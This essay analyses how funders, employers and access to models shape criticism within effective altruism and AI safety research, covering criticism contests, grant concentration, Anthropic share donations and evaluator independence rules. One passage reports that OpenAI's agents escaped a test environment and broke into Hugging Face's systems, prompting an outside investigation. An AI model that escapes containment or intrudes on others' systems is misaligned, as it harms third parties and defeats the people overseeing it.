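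GiveWell's rules left little room for anything else, although two of its $5,000 prizes went to critics of its "moral weights", the values it assigns to outcomes such as saving a life or raising a poor person's income. Open Philanthropy's contest invited a deeper challenge, because if AI is much less dangerous than the funder believes, much of its AI spending is a mistake. But an entrant could prove that AI is less dangerous without asking whether one foundation should have so much influence over the field.

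The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest is the best test because its rules were the broadest. On a strict count, four of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism itself rather than an organisation, a calculation or a particular idea. They received $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. One of them, the scientist Michael Nielsen, described a habit he called "EA judo", in which people answer a criticism by saying that accepting it would only make effective altruism more effective. A looser count would add two $1,000 prizes, one for an essay on how money can make things worse and one for an attack on the contest's assumptions.

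An essay published in September 2022 under the name Sven Rone argued that relying on rich donors like Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave the movement an incentive to adopt moral and political views that suited them. The essay did not win a prize. One judge was unsure about it but later recommended it along with other entries that had not won. FTX collapsed that November. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, called Rone "prescient", though Rone's main concern was conflicts of interest rather than fraud.

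There are innocent reasons why fundamental criticism seldom wins. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had read 170 entries complained that most critics made the same points, some dating from 2011, and that many academics were attacking an outdated version of the movement. The judge also thought that a fundamental challenge works slowly, by changing what readers notice, and that about three years later they may think differently without remembering why. A panel that has to choose winners within weeks will therefore favour entries that correct specific errors, such as a mistake in a spreadsheet. Another panellist suspected that the more an entry questioned the movement's foundations, the less clear it was about what anyone should do.

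These explanations are plausible, but they come from the judges. Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, and expected it might reach different conclusions. If such a panel scored the same 341 entries without knowing who had won, and also preferred the spreadsheets, the judges' explanations would be much more credible. Even then, the comparison would not cover criticism that nobody entered. The judge who read 170 entries thought the best criticism was never submitted, because winning would have looked unseemly for its author.

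### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint about the movement's treatment of critics came the year before these contests. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. They objected to a dominant "techno-utopian approach" that built contested values into its analysis of risk, and called for more diverse researchers and more democratic policy advice. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at an Oxford research institute that received money from Open Philanthropy.

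In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described what happened before the paper was published. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. She and Luke Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. Other people thanked the pair privately but did not want their names connected with the arguments. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

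Several funders responded publicly. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he was sorry about the experience and offered to help find money for in-depth criticism. A grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted it would be displeased did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker in the movement, expressed interest in funding critiques of popular ideas.

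Cremer had seen no evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was more worried about researchers who had influence over other people's jobs and grants and acted on what they imagined the funder wanted. Bachrach and Baratz's footnote about people who misjudge the powerful fits this case. If the funders were sincere, they did not want to suppress the paper, but people lower down nearly did so on their behalf.

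Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was poor. One commenter called it badly argued and far too broad, and said that people should not lose funding for criticizing a field's dominant ideas, but that a field could reasonably stop funding consistently bad work. Others replied that a funder can't easily tell bad work from work it disagrees with. This may be the hardest problem for any funder that promises not to punish critics, because it can keep the promise and still turn a critic down on quality, and the critic can't check whether that was the real reason. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy staff member, wrote that outsiders can't tell from a refusal why the organization made it, and that most of their guesses were wrong.

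Émile Torres, a fierce public critic of the movement, had worked with Kemp on an early draft, and one commenter thought this might explain why some reviewers found the paper hostile. Cremer, writing on the forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that the people she had complained about knew nothing of that draft, and that by then the paper was completely different. She also wrote that people in the movement had been kind to her since publication, so the reviewers' worst predictions did not come true for her. But when she sent MacAskill proposals for reform, including steps towards testing decentralised funding, he passed them to his team and she heard nothing more.

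A pseudonymous forum post, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, argued that funders' promises were hard to trust because few deep critiques, if any, received money and the grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions. A researcher in the movement asked for examples besides Cremer and Kemp. The writers replied that there would be few because critics had been deterred from publishing. They may be right, but Polsby would have objected that this answer treats the absence of examples as evidence. A better test would be for a funder to let an outsider check whether critics' grant applications did worse than those of non-critics with similar records.

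### Which fears a better design could remove

A prize does little to compensate for the loss of a grant. Open Philanthropy's contest paid an average of $1,667 per entry, and most entries got nothing. If a researcher thought that entering would reduce the chance of a later $100,000 grant by two percentage points, the expected loss would be $2,000, more than the average payment per entry. Some entrants will have expected a good essay to improve their chances of a grant, but they are unlikely to be the ones planning the most unwelcome criticism.

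| Design | Fear it reduces | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous entry | The funder will punish the critic | Yes, in the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest |
| Outside judges | The funder will reward only welcome criticism | The Future Fund planned it but collapsed |
| Several years' money, committed first | Criticism will cost the critic's next grant | In part, for the Forecasting Research Institute |
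| A third party chooses the critics | The funder will pick gentle critics | In part, by the Effective Altruism Forum |
| A duty to answer in public | The funder will ignore the criticism | In part, by GiveWell |

Anonymity is the easiest of these to provide. Two pseudonymous critics still won $5,000 each for examining Animal Charity Evaluators and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the judges learned Bates's real name only after scoring the entries. But a critic who needs interviews, data or staff can't stay anonymous for long, and an anonymous essay doesn't help its author get the next job. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously but decided against it because they wanted a community where authors need not be afraid to put their names on a dissenting paper.

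Money committed in advance suits longer work. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. The following year it gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the results of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The institute could publish those results knowing it had years of funding ahead. This is encouraging, but the tournament had ended before the grants, so Open Philanthropy may have known roughly what it was paying for. The institute would also still need to apply again. The Future Fund's collapse suggests that a funder should pay the full amount to an independent body at the start, so that critics still receive their money if the funder goes bankrupt.

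That body could also choose the critics, provided it did not depend on the same funder. The Effective Altruism Forum only partly met this condition, because Open Philanthropy was an important funder of the wider movement. Cremer wanted to go further, by breaking up the big funding bodies and giving more people control over how they distribute money. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a reply to similar proposals, objected that donors are not obliged to give up control, and that making it harder to support good causes would leave those causes with less. This is a strong objection to taking over whole fortunes, but a much weaker one to asking a foundation to let outsiders spend 1 per cent of its research budget on criticism.

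Secure money and independent selection do not oblige a funder to do anything about the criticism. GiveWell came closest to such an obligation when one of its researchers went through all 49 entries, identified 100 separate suggestions and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each. But this was voluntary, and GiveWell had warned critics that its staff might not have time to publish full responses. The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest gave Sempere a prize for a private critique of an unnamed organisation. The judges encouraged Sempere to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if the organisation had not dealt with the main points. A funder could accept the same deadline for replying to the criticisms an outside panel ranked highest, which would limit the work to a few replies a year.

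## Who pays for AI safety research and which questions it studies

Coefficient Giving, which ran the last of those contests as Open Philanthropy, conceded in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI. More donors are coming, but many of them owe their money to Anthropic, whose models are among those safety researchers examine.

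### The money in late 2026

Frontier labs do much of the research themselves. Their spending on it is hard to measure because safety work can also improve their products. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps such research inside the company because it has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five AI companies and 795 from six American universities. These counts understate the companies' influence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the six universities.

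Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It made more than 200 of these grants and credited much of the increase to a call for proposals on several research directions it prioritized. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that he wanted to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". This is a sensible worry for such a large funder, because researchers whose ideas fall outside its priorities have fewer places to seek funding.

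Coefficient has also influenced who works in the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model gains influence in a similar way, by making the researchers it favours more productive, although Coefficient does not sell AI models.

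Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put Coefficient's total giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, while TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* put it at about $7 billion. Both totals include global health and other causes, so neither shows how much went to AI safety.

Smaller donors also set research topics. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* described the projects the two funders wanted and those they would not fund. Some AI companies support research with services rather than money. Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to people studying the safety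 of models that anyone can download. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggested several directions but did not limit applicants to them.

TNW reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. The foundation's website lists "AI Resilience" as one of three priority programmes, but much of the money is for purposes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for health datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 community nonprofits.

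Public bodies also take companies' money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The institute runs the programme, much as scientists run the Health Effects Institute with money from car makers, but it too has reason to keep its partners willing to pay.

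| Funder | Published amount | Who sets the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs' own teams | No comparable figure | The companies |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $157 million in 2025 | Its staff, partly through calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026, for all causes | The foundation |
| Alignment Project | About £15 million at launch | The UK institute, with partners |
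| Astralis and Macroscopic | About $10 million for one call | The two funders |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million in grants announced in December 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum |

AI research as a whole has a broader range of funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51 per cent acknowledged public or nonprofit funding and 10 per cent acknowledged industry funding. Acknowledgements can miss the salaries companies pay their own researchers, and the figures do not separate out safety research. But they suggest that AI researchers could find other money if public funders took more interest in safety.

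### Donations paid in shares

An equity-derived donation is a gift of shares or of the money from selling them. Suppose a long-serving Anthropic employee owns shares worth $10 million and pledges $1 million of them. The company matches such pledges three for one, so charity gets $4 million in shares. The employee may put them in a donor-advised fund, an account that lets donors recommend grants years later. If a new law then cut the share price by a fifth, the employee's remaining shares would lose $1.8 million and the charitable shares would lose $800,000. The fund can avoid further losses by selling its shares, but until it does, a research group hoping for a grant from it also stands to gain from a higher share price.

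Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three pools of promised shares:

- The company put 5 per cent of its shares in a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.
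- The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of them, and Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

None of these pools is reserved for AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside safety researchers, since Anthropic created it for work that does not fit inside the company.

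Estimates from early 2026 are far too low. Transformer valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of a company worth $380 billion. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times as much, and the pledges were worth about $112 billion, three times as much. The pledges rose less than the company's value because each founder's stake, as implied by the $112 billion figure, is now only about 1.3 per cent. Any estimate needs a date because the share price moves quickly. The pledges were worth about $131 billion at the close of the first day's trading, on 19 November, and about $118 billion by 23 November.

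Some older donors also have money in AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient also has AI investments and has promised future equity from some of them to pay for mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another long-standing donor, are "pretty leveraged into AI".

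TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter, because safety funding could be worth much less in such a world. That may be true if shares fall because AI stops improving, but not if they fall because a model caused a serious accident.

### Capture or shared conviction

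Critics expect donors who have worked at Anthropic to share its view of which safety work is useful, and so to fund evaluations that fit its safety policy and pass over groups that want governments to restrain it. They do not claim that these donors will tell researchers what to find. According to Transformer, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both favour a halt to frontier development, were unlikely to receive much funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But PauseAI is a campaign group, so a funder of research could turn it down for other reasons.

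Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He led work on a new version of the company's safety policy, which recommends outside review of companies' safety claims. He has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, although some evaluators refuse such gifts.

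The funding can also be read as a community supporting what it believes in. Coefficient began supporting AI safety in 2015, years before Anthropic existed, and some people joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, so it does not oppose all regulation. But a company can support rules it expects to follow easily and oppose others.

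In a Semafor interview reported by TNW, Berger called building guardrails "a really natural role for philanthropy to play" because governments move more slowly, and said of the labs that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff. Asked about Coefficient's closeness to Anthropic, he said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He has separately said that he does not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as new donors arrive.

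Redwood Research is a good example for his case. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Redwood and METR published a joint report. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Without philanthropy, there might have been nobody qualified and independent to invite. But OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor, and it would be a harder test if donors with Anthropic shares paid for an equally searching investigation of Anthropic.

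Both readings predict many of the same grants, so a donor's sincerity doesn't help us choose between them. Every scientist in Holman and Bruner's model is honest, and the field still reaches the wrong conclusion. The two readings predict different grants only when a group's findings could cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

### What companies and universities study

If commercial interests shape safety research, we would expect companies to avoid topics that universities cover. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias.

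Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers in their sample, not only those on safety, for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks of AI products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Papers on these subjects made up 67 of 1,527 company papers (4 per cent) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6 per cent).

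This gap is small. Academics with no product to protect also wrote mostly about other things, so commercial incentives are unlikely to be the main reason for the neglect. Another possible reason is that academics cannot get the data, because companies hold the records of what people ask chatbots and what happens next, and outsiders see little of them.

The overall figures also hide differences between subjects. The percentages in the table are shares of all the generative AI papers from each group.

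| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

The share of papers about misinformation was nearly three times as large at universities as at companies. Companies devoted twice as large a share as universities to errors, which they have an obvious reason to study because customers notice them. Both groups devoted the same small share to persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them), though one might have expected companies to be more reluctant to study these topics.

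These counts are rough. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a study of people asking a chatbot about their symptoms at home. It covered only work published up to March 2025, and companies may have studied some of these risks without publishing. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief that existential risks matter most, but they can't separate the two effects with their data. Their own project campaigns for companies to disclose more about AI products, so they have a preferred agenda too.

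### Ties and topics in social media research

Researchers know more about industry ties in the study of social media, where two of the main companies, Meta and Google, also develop AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties that the journals' rules would cover in 49 per cent of the papers, but readers could have discovered a tie from the paper in only 20 per cent. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one of these ties.

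The true figure is probably higher than 49 per cent. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked at the CVs of academic editors, they found that public records had captured only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. But their definition of a tie is broad. An earlier grant from Microsoft counts even if the paper is about Twitter, so the 49 per cent is not the share of papers that companies paid for.

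The papers fell into five groups by subject. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. They were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation, much of which tested whether people would share false headlines, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. A company has good reason to prefer research on people sharing misinformation, because it attributes the problem to users' choices rather than to the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether the companies led scientists to change what they studied or chose scientists who were already studying the subjects the companies preferred.

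In the AI papers, by contrast, companies wrote relatively little about misinformation. A paper's broad topic is evidently a poor guide to whom the research might embarrass. Only reading the papers would show whether the researchers looked for the cause of the problem in the product or in its users.

### Are the neglected questions undone science?

Strauss and colleagues list many questions they think deserve more work. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on how companies moderate and filter their products' output. They also saw little research on whether safeguards still work when other businesses build products on a company's model. Critics of Anthropic-derived money worry more about the neglect of research that might lead governments to slow or stop AI development. Funders also look for gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites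 founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", though Coefficient decides which founders to fund.

A question meets the test for undone science if people with a stake want the answer, researchers could find it, funders pay for comparable work, and a powerful party would lose by the answer. The first example is whether chatbots make some people emotionally dependent. People have raised this question by suing Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. Researchers can study it, as the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did in a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 ChatGPT users, published in March 2025. Funders pay for research on other ways chatbots influence people, and the answer could hurt companies that profit from long conversations.

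The question therefore passes the test, but it would be fairer to call it underfunded than undone, because the trial shows that researchers have not ignored it completely. Strauss and colleagues searched for the word "addictive", so they may also have missed papers on loneliness or dependence that do not use it. Since their search, OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children, whose teams keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). That is an inconvenient topic for a chatbot company to support, although the sum is small.

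The second question is how governments could enforce a halt to the training of more powerful models. PauseAI and MIRI want such a halt. Researchers can already study how to monitor computer chips or inspect data centres, though they cannot test a whole treaty in advance. Funders pay for much other work on AI policy, and frontier labs and their shareholders would probably lose from a halt. But some donors pay for closely related research. In their call, Astralis and Macroscopic suggested that smaller countries could help verify international agreements, and invited work on helping the great powers coordinate. Nobody has shown that funders avoid the subject because it would hurt the labs, so the case is weaker than for gun research, where Congress openly cut the money.

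### Predictions about Anthropic's money

A critic writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 tried to make the charge of capture testable. If it is right, the critic expects to see three things within five years:

1. Donations derived from Anthropic shares make up a dominant part of AI safety nonprofits' funding, perhaps more than 40 per cent.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
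3. METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

The critic would admit to being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and if safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The first prediction could easily come true without any capture. If all other donors gave $157 million a year, the amount Coefficient spent on technical safety in 2025, $105 million a year from Anthropic shares would make up 40 per cent of the total. That $105 million is less than a thousandth of what the founders have pledged. If Anthropic's money made up 45 per cent of the funding and sources outside the industry made up the other 55, the prediction would come true, but half of the critic's own condition for being wrong would also be met.

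The second is better, because it concerns what happens to unwelcome conclusions. Somebody would have to classify the organisations now, before knowing how their budgets change. Even then, a donor might turn these groups down out of a sincere belief that binding limits are a mistake, rather than to protect the share price. The third is the weakest, because METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so if its budget grows slowly, that policy may be the reason.

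A more revealing test would compare how the same donors treat research on different companies. Donors acting on conviction should be about as willing to fund research that might produce damaging findings about Anthropic as about OpenAI, while donors protecting their Anthropic shares, even unknowingly, would be more generous towards research on OpenAI. Checking this would require seeing the applications that donors rejected as well as those they funded.

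## What AI safety researchers hold back, and which remedies could reach it

There seems to be no published survey of how often AI safety researchers keep quiet, or whom they fear when they do. In 2026 an independent group invited junior staff at safety organisations to answer a questionnaire on the subject, but it doesn't seem to have published any results. The group was interested in rank rather than funding. It also said in its invitation that hierarchy discourages staff from speaking up, so people who already thought so may have been more likely to answer.

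The nearest substitute is *Studying People to Study AI*, for which Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what kept people from doing research with human participants, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time had an average impact of 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and effects on the respondent's career only 0.93. Lack of money apparently prevents more of this work than career worries do. But a study with human participants need not offend anyone, and 71 per cent of the respondents worked in academia, so we can learn little from the survey about people who work at frontier labs or depend on access to their models.

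Some interviewees said they held back because of supervisors or colleagues. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. Another researcher avoided human studies because she expected theorists to take her less seriously as a woman if she did them.

### Pressure from an employer

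In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was his job, and that the company had objected to how he did it.

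Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported this. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and they say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

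The fired safety team members feared that their former colleagues were now "left guessing where the line is". This could easily lead to self-censorship, because someone who doesn't know which conversations are forbidden may avoid all of them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement. The company did not publicly say what each of them had done wrong, so outsiders can't judge the dismissals.

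The letter also cannot establish that anyone has become less willing to speak out since the dismissals. Before them, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. If far fewer employees signed a similar petition now, the fear that the dismissals discouraged people from speaking out would be more credible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about the company in 2024. He told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In December 2025 WIRED reported complaints from people close to OpenAI's economic research team that the company had become reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms.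 OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous.

All these people were describing an employer. A researcher at OpenAI who drops a paper for fear of dismissal would still drop it if a dozen new foundations started funding AI safety, although the foundations might offer another job. Evidence about fear of funders is even thinner. In the best-documented case, senior scholars worried about how funders would react to Cremer and Kemp's paper, but those funders later said they had no objection to it.

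### Access, jobs and shares

A nutritionist can buy a soft drink and test it. An AI safety researcher can likewise test a released model, but needs the company's permission to study unreleased models or see how the company monitors them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

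METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

This is probably the clearest published account of an AI safety organisation holding something back. A careful editor might have cut the weak claims anyway. The missing comparisons matter more, because a government or a customer would want to know which company is the least safe. Here METR was worried about access rather than money.

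Researchers' careers also tie them to the labs. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research, which tests models for frontier labs. An evaluator's staff may therefore hope to work for a company they are testing, or have friends there. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. That may be so, but evaluators without such ties would probably be hard to find, because few people outside the labs understand these systems and most of those who do probably know someone inside.

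Shares give employees a reason to delay criticising their company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his promised shares, and then warned publicly about the dangers of AI. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop*. He still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

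One man giving up his shares doesn't show how many others are waiting to sell theirs before they speak. Many Anthropic employees can't sell until spring 2027, so people who leave before and after that date could be compared. If a much larger proportion of the later leavers criticise the company, the shares may have been keeping some of them quiet. The comparison needs proportions rather than a count of critics, because more people will probably leave once they can sell.

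### What the written rules reach

METR has tightened its published rule on donations. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it turned down donations from AI companies, their executives, and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. Its website now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR also lists pooled funds among its supporters, so the rule's effect depends partly on who pays into and controls those funds. It still accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

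Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, does paid work for frontier labs. It asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes, charges at least what a commercial consultant would, and discloses who sponsored the research. Its *Funders* page lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The page also shows that a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplied $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with a listed amount. These figures leave out contract income and small gifts, but a researcher at Epoch probably has more reason to worry about Coefficient's opinion than about xAI's. Epoch also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes more important.

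Apollo Research generally wants labs to pay the market rate for its evaluations. It refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

In March, Transformer reported that Anthropic's scaling policy, its main safety policy, required outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet the rule on shares while being funded largely by gifts from Anthropic's shareholders. METR doesn't take such gifts, but the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer checked.

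| Organisation | Rule | Effect on agenda-setting | Effect on self-censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies or frontier lab employees | Labs can't choose topics by paying for them, but still control access | Removes fear of losing a lab's gift, but not its cooperation |
| Epoch AI | Lab contracts, with editorial independence | Epoch turns down projects it thinks unimportant, but clients choose what to pay for | Client can't change the report, but may not come back |
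| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that don't depend on the result | None, since the lab buys the evaluation | Removes the reward for a good result, but not the hope of another contract |
| Anthropic | Evaluators own none of its shares | None | Removes the evaluator's own stake in the share price |

Coefficient Giving says its rules bar its own staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. This may prevent a grantmaker from profiting personally from a decision, but it does nothing for a grantee who is afraid of that grantmaker.

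METR's rule does the most to protect the choice of research topics. METR says its independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising. This is believable as far as money goes, but a promising study of a lab's internal systems also requires the lab to grant access.

### A critical assessment with most of the evidence missing

METR's examination of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 tested how much an evaluator in this position can say. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast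 would not have surprised them.

In August, the public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

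An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill can publish serious criticism of it more than once and still be invited back. This is evidence against the claim that needing access always keeps evaluators silent.

Readers can't check most of the criticism, however. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what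 is missing.

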